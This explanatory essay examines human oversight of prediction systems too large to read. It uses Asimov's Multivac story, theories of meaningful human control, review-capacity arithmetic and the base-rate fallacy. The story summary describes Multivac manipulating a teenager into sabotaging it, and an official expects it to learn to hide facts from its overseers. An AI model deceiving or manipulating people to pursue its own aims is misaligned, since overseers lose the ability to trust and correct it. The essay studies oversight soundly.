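# Human oversight of an automated prediction system whose output is too large to read

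## What is the problem of the report nobody can read?

In human oversight of an automated prediction system, a named person, the overseer, monitors the system and intervenes when it goes wrong. This is manageable when the system makes ten predictions a day. Some systems make far more predictions than anyone can read, but the overseer is still responsible for the results.

In Isaac Asimov's short story *All the Troubles of the World* (1958), Multivac is a computer that has grown for fifty years until it fills Washington. Each day it takes in four billion sets of facts about individual people and extrapolates them by one day. Its output includes a list of crimes that people may be about to commit. Local Correction Departments receive the data for their own areas, and the full report goes to the Central Board of Corrections, whose chairman, Bernard Gulliman, is four weeks into a one-year term.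 He receives it each morning as a stack of paper about six inches thick, and he knows by now that nobody expects him to read it.

Gulliman looks for one heading, first-degree murder, because the public judges Multivac by its record on that crime. This morning the heading has two entries, each predicting that a named person may commit the crime and giving the probability. Neither probability is above 15 percent. He calls his coordinator, Ali Othman, who tells him that the potential criminals and victims are under observation and that the probabilities are already dropping. Then he skims the rest, notices at least two thousand predicted wife-beatings, and guesses that perhaps 30 percent of them will happen anyway. On a later day he reads only the summary, which pleases him.

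One crime is missing from his list because Othman and his assistant, Rafe Leemy, have kept it off. It is the destruction of Multivac, and the entry names Joseph Manners, a mild man in Baltimore who truthfully insists that he is planning nothing. The staff place him under observation, then house arrest, then actual arrest, but the probability keeps rising. They have misread the entry, which refers to his sixteen-year-old son, Ben. Multivac keeps no separate file on anyone under eighteen, so the father's file also covers Ben. Ben goes to a public booth where anyone can put a question to Multivac and asks how to help his father. Multivac gives him directions that lead into the machine itself and towards a lever that would burn out enough circuits for a month of repairs. Officers seize him before he reaches it. Othman concludes that Multivac arranged the whole sequence, starting with the accusation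 against the father. He asks Multivac what it wants more than anything else, and it answers that it wants to die.

The story illustrates the problem but is not evidence about real systems. Asimov's machine has virtually wiped out crime, whereas crime prediction outside fiction has a poor record. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026), a critical assessment of claims about AI, attributes this to the subject matter. Past data can support a weather forecast because weather follows physical laws, but a forecast from social data comes true only if the future repeats the past. In some cases, according to the same paper, the predictions of policing software were accurate less than one percent of the time. Gulliman can assume that a probability on his list means roughly what it appears to mean, but the overseer of such software cannot. A real system can also be difficult to oversee without having a wish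 to die, or any wish at all. The story is useful because Gulliman's position at his desk combines four difficulties that are easy to confuse with one another.

### Volume, selection, dependence and responsibility

The most obvious problem is volume. Office paper runs to about 250 sheets an inch, so a six-inch report has some 1,500 sheets. At a minute a sheet, Gulliman would need 25 hours to read it, and the next report arrives after 24. Dividing the work helps up to a point. The local departments may well read their own portions and cover everything between them, but then nobody has seen the whole. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in a 1971 essay that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon*, 2015). He also said that a new information-processing unit eases the load on the rest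 of an organisation only if it takes over more information than it puts out. Multivac's report only adds to Gulliman's reading, because no chairman ever had to read the four billion files that go into the machine. This is true even though Multivac seems to meet Simon's condition easily, since only six inches of paper come out.

If Gulliman cannot read everything, someone or something has to choose what he sees. Shortening the report makes this problem of selection worse, because a one-page report gives more power to whoever cuts it down. Gulliman chooses which heading to look at, but not what goes into the summary or what his staff leave off the list. Simon regarded withholding information as part of the purpose of an information system. *Information and Attention*, a commentary on the same essay, highlights his view that the crucial question is how much information the system allows to be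 withheld from others. Honest and dishonest filtering both withhold information, and the recipient cannot tell them apart by looking at what arrives, just as Gulliman cannot tell from his list that the Manners entry is missing.

Othman's conduct fits the sociologist Max Weber's account of officials. In his essay "Bureaucracy", reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, Weber wrote that a political master always faces trained officials as a dilettante faces an expert, and that bureaucracies increase their advantage by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret. Gulliman has had four weeks in the job, while Othman has worked with Multivac for most of his life. Weber also thought an absolute monarch was in some ways weaker than a constitutional one, because the absolute monarch gets his information only from the bureaucracy, while the constitutional king can also draw on public criticism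 of the experts. Gulliman is an elected politician, but he resembles the absolute monarch because he hears about threats to Multivac only from the people who run it.

Even if Othman had passed on every entry, Gulliman would still depend on Multivac for what he knows about it. When he wants to know whether the machine could predict disease as well as crime, he orders an analysis of its capacity, which Multivac carries out with a favourable result. The warning of danger to Multivac also comes from the machine itself. Othman believes that the warning appeared only because Multivac could not yet overcome its instructions to report the risk, and he expects it to learn to hide facts with practice.

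Deceit can mislead people who depend on the system, but a gap in its records is a more ordinary cause. Each time the staff reran the Manners figures, they got a new probability against the same misleading name, because the calculation used the same files. They found their mistake when an officer at the house mentioned by telephone that the younger son had gone. Othman could combine this with what he already knew about how Multivac files its data on minors.

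The last difficulty is that the person responsible for the result has little control over it. Eight murders took place under the previous chairman. Gulliman intends to be the first chairman with none, and he expects to benefit politically. Yet little that he does affects the number. When Othman tells him that the daily lists have shrunk by 8 percent since his first week, Asimov remarks that this is "No fault of his own" and that the electorate will not know it. Gulliman does have formal power. He gives orders, he threatens to punish Othman if a murder happens, and Othman needs his permission to use the Multivac line in the chairman's office. But he does not know when to use that power. He is congratulating himself on a list with no murders while his staff deal with the worst emergency in Multivac's history.

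These difficulties can occur separately. If a system makes only five predictions a day, its overseer can read them all but may have no other source of information about how well the system works. Another overseer may have excellent independent statistics but no authority to change anything.

### The vocabulary of prediction, in one small town

In an invented town of 10,000 adults, 50 will commit a burglary next month if nobody interferes. The base rate, meaning how common the predicted event is in the whole population, is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5 percent.

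The town buys a system that examines records on each adult and predicts the probability that the person will commit a burglary. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes prediction as using patterns in what people can observe to make a conjecture about an uncertain outcome. If the system works well, a probability of 15 percent means that about 15 of every 100 people with that score would commit a burglary.

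The police cannot visit 10,000 people, so they set a threshold for action, the probability at which they act, at 10 percent. The system prints an entry for each of the 200 people at or above it. Thirty of these people would have committed a burglary. The other 170 entries are false alarms, entries for burglaries that would not have happened. Twenty future burglars have no entry, and each of their burglaries is a miss. The overseer is the police superintendent, whose job is to monitor this process and step in when it goes wrong.

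With other thresholds the same system gives other results:

| Threshold | Entries | Correct entries | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 40 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 10 percent | 200 | 30 | 170 | 20 |
| 5 percent | 400 | 44 | 356 | 6 |

Lowering the threshold from 10 percent to 5 percent catches 14 more burglars, adds 186 false alarms and doubles the length of the report. So choosing a threshold partly determines how much there is to read. Multivac's list works a little differently, since it includes crimes of quite low probability and the staff usually wait for the probability to rise before acting, except perhaps for murder.

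An overseer who asks how accurate the system is may get a useless answer. *Classification* gives the example of a predictor that always forecasts no traffic death. It is right about nearly everyone because fatal accidents are rare, but it has no value. In the town, the system with the 10 percent threshold is wrong about 190 people (170 false alarms and 20 misses), so it is right about 98.1 percent of the population. A blank report that names no one would be right about 99.5 percent, because it would be wrong only about the 50 burglars.

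The arithmetic behind this is short. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University break the overall error into the base rate and two error rates. In the town, the system misses 40 percent of the burglars and wrongly lists about 1.7 percent of everyone else. Weighting each rate by the size of its group gives

0.005 × 0.40 + 0.995 × 0.017 ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percent. The burglars are such a small group that the misses hardly affect the total, although preventing burglaries was the reason for buying the system.

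The base rate also affects how likely a single entry is to be correct. If 500 of the 10,000 adults were going to commit a burglary and both error rates stayed the same, the report would contain 300 correct entries and about 162 false alarms. Nearly two thirds of the entries would be correct, compared with 15 percent in the original town, even though the system would be no better at telling burglars from other people. The rarest crimes therefore tend to produce the least reliable entries, and Gulliman checks the heading for first-degree murder, which is very rare in his world.

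All these counts describe what would happen if the police did not intervene. *Classification* points out that the standard mathematics assumes that acting on a prediction does not change the outcome. That assumption fails once an officer visits someone because of a prediction.

### A system that predicts and a system that decides

To decide what to do about a probability, the town also has to compare the harm of two mistakes, a needless police visit and a missed burglary. Suppose the needless visit does harm *c*, the missed burglary does harm *m*, and correct outcomes do no harm. For a person with probability *p*, the expected harm is *p* × *m* if the police stay away and (1 − *p*) × *c* if they visit. Visiting therefore does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *c* / (*c* + *m*).

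If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. The town's threshold of 10 percent makes sense only if a missed burglary is nine times as bad as a needless visit. Course notes from the University of Toronto apply the same reasoning to the courts, where the two mistakes are jailing a person who would not have reoffended and releasing a person who does. They cite a theorem by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, according to which a single threshold on the true probability always minimizes the total expected harm. The theorem does not specify how bad each mistake is compared with the other, and the town cannot learn that from more data about burglars. Whoever sets the threshold makes that judgment, perhaps without noticing.

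If people decide what to do about each entry in a system's output, the system only predicts. It also makes decisions when its output leads to action without anyone choosing. Multivac does both. It predicts crimes, and the Corrections staff decide whether to observe or arrest. But it also picks which applicants get spectators' tickets to the ceremony at which eighteen-year-olds are sworn in, and no official appears to review its choice.

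An advisory system can start making the decisions without any change to its software. If the superintendent issues a standing order to visit everyone on the list, printing an entry becomes the decision to visit, even if the manual still describes the system as advisory. The arrest of Joseph Manners comes close to this. The arresting officer will not tell him the reason, and the staff go on holding him because of a number the system produced, although a psychic probe finds no sign of a crime.

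TeachPrivacy, a blog on privacy and security, takes a stronger view in a commentary on another Multivac story. It argues that organisations use algorithmic predictions to control the future, not to understand it. One of its examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case in which a court had such a prediction when it sentenced a defendant. The claim fits cases in which a prediction about a person becomes a reason for doing something to that person, but it does not fit all prediction, since a weather service does not control the rain.

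For the overseer, a system that predicts differs from one that decides mainly in timing. When a system only predicts, someone can look at the evidence between the entry and the action. When a system decides, the overseer can examine individual cases only afterwards, and any earlier control has to come through the rules: the threshold, the data, and the actions the system may set off. Gulliman's Board has time to check before acting, but Othman and Leemy, not Gulliman, use it, because they have read the entry and he has not.

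## What makes oversight meaningful rather than nominal?

Oversight is nominal when it exists on paper but the overseer lacks the time, information or power to change the result. Gulliman's oversight of Multivac could still be nominal even though he has a title, an office and a daily report. Judging it requires examining what he knows and can do.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and they argue that an effective overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

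### Four conditions, tested on Gulliman

An overseer has *causal power* if he can establish a "sufficient causal connection" to the risk. How much power is sufficient depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas the overseer of a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its output and report problems to the supplier. Someone who can only watch has no causal power, and neither does someone whose only options are what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. An option can be real even if using it would be a bad idea, such as stopping a production line for no reason.

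A lack of real options also affects how overseers see themselves. In the study *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a system and a drone crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

Gulliman has some causal power. He could order the release of Joseph Manners if he knew about him. His power over Multivac itself is doubtful. He believes that losing the machine even briefly would bring down the government and the economy, so no chairman would be willing to switch it off. Asimov does not say whether a chairman has the authority to do so.

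*Epistemic access* means that the overseer knows enough to make a decision, including what the system is doing, what the risks are, and which action would reduce them. This does not require perfect knowledge, so Gulliman does not have to read six inches of paper. He comes close to meeting the condition for the two murders on his list, since he knows the probabilities and Othman tells him what the district offices are doing. He fails completely for the threat to Multivac. He does not know about the entry or the arrest, so he cannot ask whether his staff have arrested the right person.

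Sterz and colleagues say that preselecting the outputs a person reviews can improve epistemic access. In hiring, a tool could filter out the evaluations that were obviously fair, leaving the overseer far fewer to review. Gulliman's list is also preselected, but that does not help him, because he cannot find out what his staff have left off it.

An overseer has *self-control* if he can decide on any course of action open to him and then follow through. Intoxication, severe lack of sleep and boredom can all take this away. For example, a person watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be unable to stop his mind from wandering if nothing ever happens. Gulliman has self-control. He has grown casual about the morning report and glances through it for amusement, but nothing prevents him from making a decision and carrying it out.

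To have *fitting intentions*, meaning intentions that suit the role, an overseer must want to reduce risks while giving suitable weight to the interests of everyone affected. A racist who supervises a university admissions system could meet the other three conditions and still overrule the system whenever it ranked applicants of colour highly. Gulliman is nothing like this, but his intentions are only partly fitting. He wants to prevent murders, and his hope of good publicity does not make that a bad aim. But he tells Othman that he may accept excuses for other crimes, and he never asks how many people the Corrections officers have watched or held for nothing. His political record improves with every murder his staff prevent and does not suffer from false alarms.

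Gulliman also misses information because of this weakness. Othman withholds the Manners entry from him because he thinks that elected politicians have to protect themselves and that Gulliman would interfere.

Lack of time can undermine the four conditions, although time is not one of them. An overseer who has only a few seconds to react to a warning may not learn enough to judge it, and one whose override is available for only a split second may not manage to use it. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. They call oversight effective when it is effective enough for the context, but they leave open how much is enough. Gulliman's oversight would fall short of any threshold, because he cannot act on an emergency he has never heard of.

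### Tracking and tracing

A different account came out of the debate on autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments wanted these weapons to stay under "meaningful human control", but had no detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapt a theory of moral responsibility in which people control their actions when the process behind those actions responds to reasons and is their own. They apply the theory to a whole arrangement of machines, operators and designers, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

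*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would behave differently if either were different. One example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The town's burglary system could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it gave high scores to people the police had often stopped, and the police had so far stopped mostly burglars. Its results would look good until the police began stopping people for some other reason.

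*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both its capabilities and possible effects, and that others may legitimately hold that person accountable for those effects. The same person has to meet both requirements. Otherwise, the programmers of a weapon may know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

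Multivac and its staff fail the tracking condition in the Manners case. The reason to hold a man is that he is dangerous, but the staff keep holding Manners after their own probe finds no sign of a crime. They do better on tracing because Othman knows the machine well, including the filing rule he forgets to apply, and can expect to answer for the result. Gulliman knows that the public will judge him but does not understand the machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates failed tracing with a manager similar to Gulliman, whom the organisation names as responsible but who does not understand the system and cannot change it. Under the original definition, however, a system with such a manager still meets the tracing condition if somebody else qualifies.

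The two accounts can therefore differ on a system whose named overseer is useless but whose chief analyst is excellent. They differ more sharply on wrongdoing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They conclude that she has meaningful control, because the weapon serves her reasons, bad as they are, and she understands what it does and is plainly culpable for the attack. Under the standard of Sterz and colleagues, she cannot be an effective overseer because her intentions do not fit the role. The same would be true of a superintendent in the town who knew that most of the entries were false alarms but kept sending officers because he enjoyed frightening one neighbourhood.

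The accounts disagree because they have different purposes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want someone to be responsible for what the system does, and even a wrongdoer can be responsible. Sterz and colleagues want to reduce risk. They hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so the commander passes that part of their test and fails only on her intentions. Her oversight is harmful, but it isn't nominal, since she has all the information and power she needs. More time or better reports would not improve it.

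The 2018 account leaves open whose reasons the system has to track, and much depends on the answer. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can track proximal reasons perfectly and fail to track distal ones. Multivac's staff could follow every instruction Gulliman gives about murder and still defeat the public's purposes in having a Board of Corrections. The paper also discusses a proposal that only good reasons should count, whatever actually moves the person in charge. This would bring the two accounts closer, because the superintendent's malice would no longer be a reason worth tracking. But if a good reason is a reason for anyone to act, tracking it does not show whose reasons the system follows. The proposal then no longer helps to identify who is responsible, which was the point of the theory.

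### Entry-level and system-level oversight

Most organisations divide oversight among several people, which a test of one person can miss. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. This standard is harder to apply than a checklist of the overseer's qualities, because someone has to estimate how much harm would have occurred without the oversight.

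The framework has at least three layers. In *real-time oversight*, people stop, change or override single outputs before they do harm. In *systemic oversight*, they watch the system over a longer period and retrain it, redesign it, or change the work around it. In *compliance oversight*, they enforce legal and contractual obligations. One worked example is a system that scores job applicants from recorded video interviews. It may underrate people with poor audio, especially if English is not their first language, because it transcribes their answers badly. The table compares this example with the town's burglary report.

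| Layer | Job applicants | Burglary report |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A hiring manager checks the audio and transcription for one applicant and can ignore the score | An officer checks one entry before a visit |
| Systemic | A technician watches how scores shift between groups and can stop the system | An analyst compares predictions with outcomes and can have the threshold changed |
| Compliance | Compliance officers judge whether reported problems are unfair and can stop the system | A lawyer checks whether the visits are lawful |

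Entry-level oversight means checking individual predictions before or after anyone acts on them. It includes the real-time layer and reviews of the previous day's visits. System-level oversight, the work of the systemic layer, means checking how the system performs over many predictions, and changing or stopping it. Compliance staff may do either, depending on whether they are looking at one unlawful arrest or a pattern of them.

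In Asimov's story, Othman, Leemy and the district offices handle individual entries. Gulliman does a little oversight of the system as a whole when he asks how the daily lists have changed since his first week, but a shorter list does not show that its entries are right. Nobody appears to check compliance with the law. Joseph Manners tells the officer who arrests him that the law forbids arresting anyone merely for planning a crime, and the officer takes him away anyway.

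Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three increasingly demanding grades of effectiveness. In *handover*, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The town's police could go back to patrolling on their own judgment, but Gulliman has no such fallback if he is right about what would happen without Multivac. In *error detection*, the overseer recognises inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. *Synergy* requires the overseer to correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, well enough that people and system together do better than either would alone. A superintendent who crossed out all 200 names on the burglary report would remove 170 false alarms but also the 30 correct entries.

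### Can someone who reads no entries oversee the system?

There is a good case that people can oversee a system without taking part in every decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines an overseer as someone who is prepared and in a position to monitor a system's operations and to intervene to reduce its risks substantially. Such a person can step in when needed without being part of each decision, whereas someone who signs every entry without judging it is part of each decision but does not oversee anything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise reject the view that a human operator must approve each attack. They argue that a person can have control without being close to the event in space or time, but they insist that commanders must really understand the weapon and not merely follow a procedure.

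Some faults are also invisible in a single entry. If the report gives a woman a 15 percent chance of committing a burglary, the prediction may have been good whether or not she commits one. Only a large group of people with similar scores can show whether about 15 percent of them do, so a superintendent who read every entry and nothing else would never find out. The same applies to a system that treats one group of applicants slightly worse than another.

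Reading everything can also be a poor use of the overseer's time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave groups of three people 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, which is less than 15 seconds an answer. Many participants tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches like looking for unjustly awarded points where they knew the AI to be weak, or concentrating on borderline cases. The study had only four groups, and this finding concerns how the work felt rather than how many errors they caught.

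The case against overseeing only the system as a whole is that it can miss mistakes about individuals. Even if the town's report is perfectly calibrated, so that its stated probabilities match how often burglaries occur, officers will still visit 170 people who would have done nothing, and the report's accuracy on average doesn't help them. No reader could have caught some of these false alarms, because the evidence did point to those people. Others contain a mistake that a careful reader might notice, such as a file that mixes up two people. One mix-up among thousands of entries hardly changes the average, so the system-level overseer will probably never see it. Sterz and colleagues report that one hope for human oversight is that people may be better than machines at judging single or unusual cases, but people can do this only if they look at those cases.

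In the story, Mrs Manners says the officers could at least tell the family what the accusation is, so that they could fight it and explain. Neither the fall in crime nor Gulliman's pleasing summary helps her husband before he eventually goes free. Othman says the family must receive compensation for false imprisonment.

A defender of system-level oversight can reply that Manners's entry needed a careful check, but not necessarily by Gulliman. Othman and Leemy studied it repeatedly and still got it wrong. The mistake came from the filing rule, which affected every family with children under eighteen. A system-level overseer could have ordered the staff to check for children before acting on any entry that named a parent, which would have protected Manners better than another reader who missed the same thing.

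The reply works only if somebody checks the entries. A person who reads none of them can still oversee the system meaningfully if they have independent information about its performance and the power to change it. But they cannot protect an individual from a mistake that occurs only once. If an entry can lead to an arrest, someone else must have the time to examine it and the authority to stop the arrest. For a less serious action, such as sending a leaflet on home security, the town might reasonably rely on system-level oversight alone.

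## How much of the output can people check?

Asimov remarks that no human could read Gulliman's report, and checking it would be harder still. Reading the whole stack at a minute a sheet would take 25 hours. That pace would let a reader see what the entries contain, but finding out whether they are right would take far longer.

### Checking a six-inch report

Asimov does not give the number of entries, so any estimate depends on assumptions. If the 1,500 sheets are printed on one side with 50 entries each, the report contains 75,000 entries. Suppose a checker needs five minutes per entry to open the file, confirm that it belongs to the right person and see whether the evidence supports the probability. A full check would then take 6,250 hours. A checker working six hours a day could check 72 entries, so the Board would need about 1,040 checkers to finish the report in a day.

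Coverage is the share of entries that a person checks at the required depth. If Gulliman did nothing else all day, he would check 72 of the 75,000 entries, or about 0.1 percent. At 30 seconds an entry, coverage would be about 1 percent. If each entry took half an hour, perhaps because the checker had to telephone the district office, the Board would need 6,250 people to check them all.

A world government could plausibly employ the 1,040 people needed for a full check. In the story, it already has one army of civil servants feeding data to Multivac and another interpreting its answers. But Gulliman still could not judge all the entries himself. If each checker referred one doubtful entry a day to him, he would need about 87 hours to examine each day's referrals, so someone would again have to choose which ones he saw.

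### When the work exceeds the time available

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, studies institutions such as patent offices and courts, where AI makes it easy to submit more than officials can review. Naito expresses the limit as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

*V* is the number of outputs that need review in a period. *L* is the reviewer time each output takes at the depth the institution requires, and *C* is the reviewer time available in the period for review at that depth. For Gulliman, *V* is 75,000 entries a day, *L* is five minutes and *C* is six hours. The load, V × L, is 6,250 hours, and coverage is C/(VL).

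When there is more output than reviewers can check thoroughly, they have to skip some of it or examine each item less closely. Naito cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Naito's *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), an earlier preprint that was not peer reviewed, argues that oversight becomes nominal if the overload persists.

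Suppose the system produces *V* outputs per period, each output contains an error with probability *p*, and reviewers detect an error with probability *d*. On average, *Vp* outputs per period contain errors. Reviewers find *Vpd* of them and miss the other *Vp*(1 − *d*).

In a crime forecast, "error" has to mean a mistake that a checker could find, such as a mixed-up file. A false alarm is not enough to show an error, because a sound probability can also produce one. Suppose 2 percent of Gulliman's entries contain such a mistake, and a checker who examines a faulty entry finds the mistake four times out of five.

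| Checkers | Coverage | *d* | Errors found per day | Errors undetected per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,040 | about 100 percent | 0.8 | 1,200 | 300 |
| 104 | about 10 percent | 0.08 | 120 | 1,380 |
| 1 | about 0.1 percent | 0.0008 | 1 | 1,499 |

The Board learns only about the mistakes its checkers find. If the report doubled to 150,000 entries, a single checker would still examine 72 of them and find about one mistake a day, while the undetected mistakes would rise to 2,999. An official who relied on the number of reported mistakes would notice no change. He could estimate the true rate if the checker picked entries at random, but most of the mistakes would remain in the report.

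A more accurate system does not necessarily solve this. In Naito's example, an agency receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate, so the number of harmful approvals still rises by half.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied code review at a company whose programmers had adopted AI tools. Programmers there submit code changes as pull requests, which colleagues can review before the changes take effect. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and handled the extra work by approving more of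 them without comment. If a written comment is a sign of careful review, the company's capacity for careful review grew little faster than its number of reviewers.

The effect on errors is less clear. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, and automated reviewers covered about 84 percent of pull requests by the end. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss many defects. Their case supports Naito's prediction about coverage but does not settle the one about undetected errors.

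*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports how often people reviewed code changes in 224 organisations. They reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and this rate hardly changed over time. For the contributors who automated most heavily, the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024, before the AI tools came into use, to below 30 percent. Automation cannot explain the whole difference between the two groups, because it existed before the tools did. The decline was smaller, to about 40 percent, in a fixed group of repositories that stayed active.

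### Why hiring may only delay the overload

An institution that still has spare capacity can hire more reviewers each year. Naito compares a load that grows at a compound rate with a capacity that grows by the same amount every year:

load after *t* years = W₀(1 + g)^t

capacity after *t* years = C₀(1 + at)

W₀ and C₀ are the initial load and capacity. The load grows at an annual rate *g*, which combines growth in the number of outputs with growth in the time each one takes. Capacity grows each year by a fraction *a* of C₀. Naito proves that if *g* is above zero, the load eventually exceeds the capacity, however much spare capacity there was at the start, because compound growth adds a larger amount each year while steady hiring adds the same amount.

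For example, an agency might have 100 hours of checking time a day and need only 50. The time it needs grows by 30 percent a year, and it adds 10 hours of daily capacity each year.

| Year | Load, hours a day | Capacity, hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 65 | 110 |
| 2 | 85 | 120 |
| 3 | 110 | 130 |
| 4 | 143 | 140 |

The agency starts with twice the capacity it needs and runs out in less than four years. Without the hiring, it would run out in about 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3), the time a load growing by 30 percent a year takes to double. Doubling a fixed capacity would therefore delay the overload by another 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95 percent cut in the load would delay it by only 11.4 years.

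Slowing the growth has a larger effect. With fixed capacity, reducing the growth rate from 30 to 15 percent multiplies the time until the load exceeds capacity by almost 1.9. If the load stops growing before it reaches capacity, reviewers can keep up indefinitely. They can also keep up if their capacity grows at the same compound rate as the load, but then the agency has to hire more people each year than the year before.

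Gulliman's daily lists are getting shorter, so the proposition does not describe them. If he is the only reader, he is overloaded from the start, with about a thousandth of the capacity he needs. His load could still grow as Multivac predicts more kinds of events. It added wife-beating to its predictable crimes only five years before the story, and Gulliman hopes to add disease. If disease predictions went into the same report, it could get longer even while crime kept falling.

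### Capping what people have to review

Naito proposes limiting the work that reaches reviewers. The institution caps their total review time, for example at 100 hours a week. It uses its records to find the workload at which errors become more common, and sets the cap safely below that. Reviewers take submissions from a queue, give each one the time it needs, and carry over what they don't finish.

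Ordinary submissions enter the queue directly. If a submission is unusually long or complex, or its author has already used up an allowance, the author bears an extra cost. The complexity score comes from an automatic count of features such as pages and patent claims. Nobody judges the content at this point, because that would use the time the cap is meant to protect, and an AI system doing it could make its own mistakes.

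To show that such a scheme is possible, Naito describes a version that requires people to wait. With a base time of two hours, a submission scoring eight times the complexity threshold would require someone with verified identity to wait sixteen hours. This would be hard on people with disabilities and those who live far from an office, while a rich applicant could hire others to wait. Naito does not recommend this version and asks for less burdensome ones.

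The cap limits the reviewers' workload but cannot ensure that every applicant gets a decision. If the work admitted exceeds the cap on average, the queue grows without limit. If demand keeps growing at a compound rate, the institution can keep the queue bounded only by admitting a shrinking share of that demand. In Naito's simulation, the full set of measures delayed the overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. After ten years, half of the demand in the median run still exceeded capacity, compared with 82 percent without the measures. These results depend on assumed ranges, and in most runs the delay disappears if applicants learn to get around the complexity score within about six years.

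Naito defends the cap mainly by arguing that an overloaded institution rations its attention anyway, through delay or careless review. With an explicit cap, people can at least see the rationing and challenge it.

The model also has limits for crime prediction. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, so an agency would have to measure its own review times and error rates before using it. Gulliman's figure of 1,040 checkers depends on a guess that each entry takes five minutes. Naito also assumes an open population of submitters whose output the institution does not control. The paper excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff because the hospital controls its caseload. A public agency with a prediction system is more like the hospital, because nobody submits entries to it and it can shorten its list by raising its own threshold.

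A queue like the one for patent applications is harder to use for predictions, because a prediction about tomorrow cannot wait a month. If the checkers do not reach an entry in time, the agency has to act on it unchecked or discard it. An agency that caps its daily forecast therefore has to decide which predictions to give up.

### Why rare crimes fill the list with false alarms

In the burglary town, 0.5 percent of adults were going to commit the crime, and 15 percent of the entries were correct. Suppose another system covers 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 will commit a much rarer crime. The system lists 90 percent of the future offenders and wrongly lists 1 percent of everyone else. It catches 90 offenders and misses 10. But 1 percent of the other 999,900 people is 9,999 people, so the share of correct entries is

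90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.009,

or about 0.9 percent. It is tempting to reason that a system which wrongly lists only 1 percent of innocent people must be 99 percent certain about anyone it lists. epicenter.works' *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR* describes this mistake, which ignores how few offenders there are to find.

Catching more offenders would barely improve the list. If the system found all 100, about 1 percent of its entries would be correct. If it still found 90 but wrongly listed only 0.1 percent of innocent people, the share would rise to about 8 percent. For half the entries to be correct, it could wrongly list only about one innocent person in 11,000. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* similarly concludes that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate limits the performance of software that looks for break-ins to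 computer systems.

Terrorist plots are rarer still. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* reports a rough estimate by the security expert Bruce Schneier that data mining for terrorists would produce tens of millions of false alarms for every real threat it uncovered.

A list that is 0.9 percent correct is about 89 times better than one made by tossing a coin. In a 2012 comment on Schneier's post *Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy*, a reader objected to comparing such a list unfavorably with a coin toss. Tossing a coin for each person in the population would produce a list of about 500,000 people, including 50 offenders, so only 0.01 percent of the entries would be correct. The system's list can be useful as a place to start looking, even though a single entry is very weak evidence against the person it names.

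Austrian authorities produce a real list of this kind when they compare airline passenger records with police databases and other criteria. According to EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, the authorities received 7,633,867 records between February and 14 May 2019, had about 490 hits a day that needed further checking, and confirmed 51 matches. If the daily average held throughout, that is roughly one confirmed match for every 700 to 1,000 hits.

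EU law requires staff to review every automated match and confirm or discard it (European Commission, 2020). According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the EU's Court of Justice acknowledged the "fairly substantial number" of false positives and held that the system's suitability essentially depends on this human check working properly. The great majority of hits were false, but there were few enough for a small team to check. At five minutes each, 490 hits would take about 41 hours, or a day's work for seven people.

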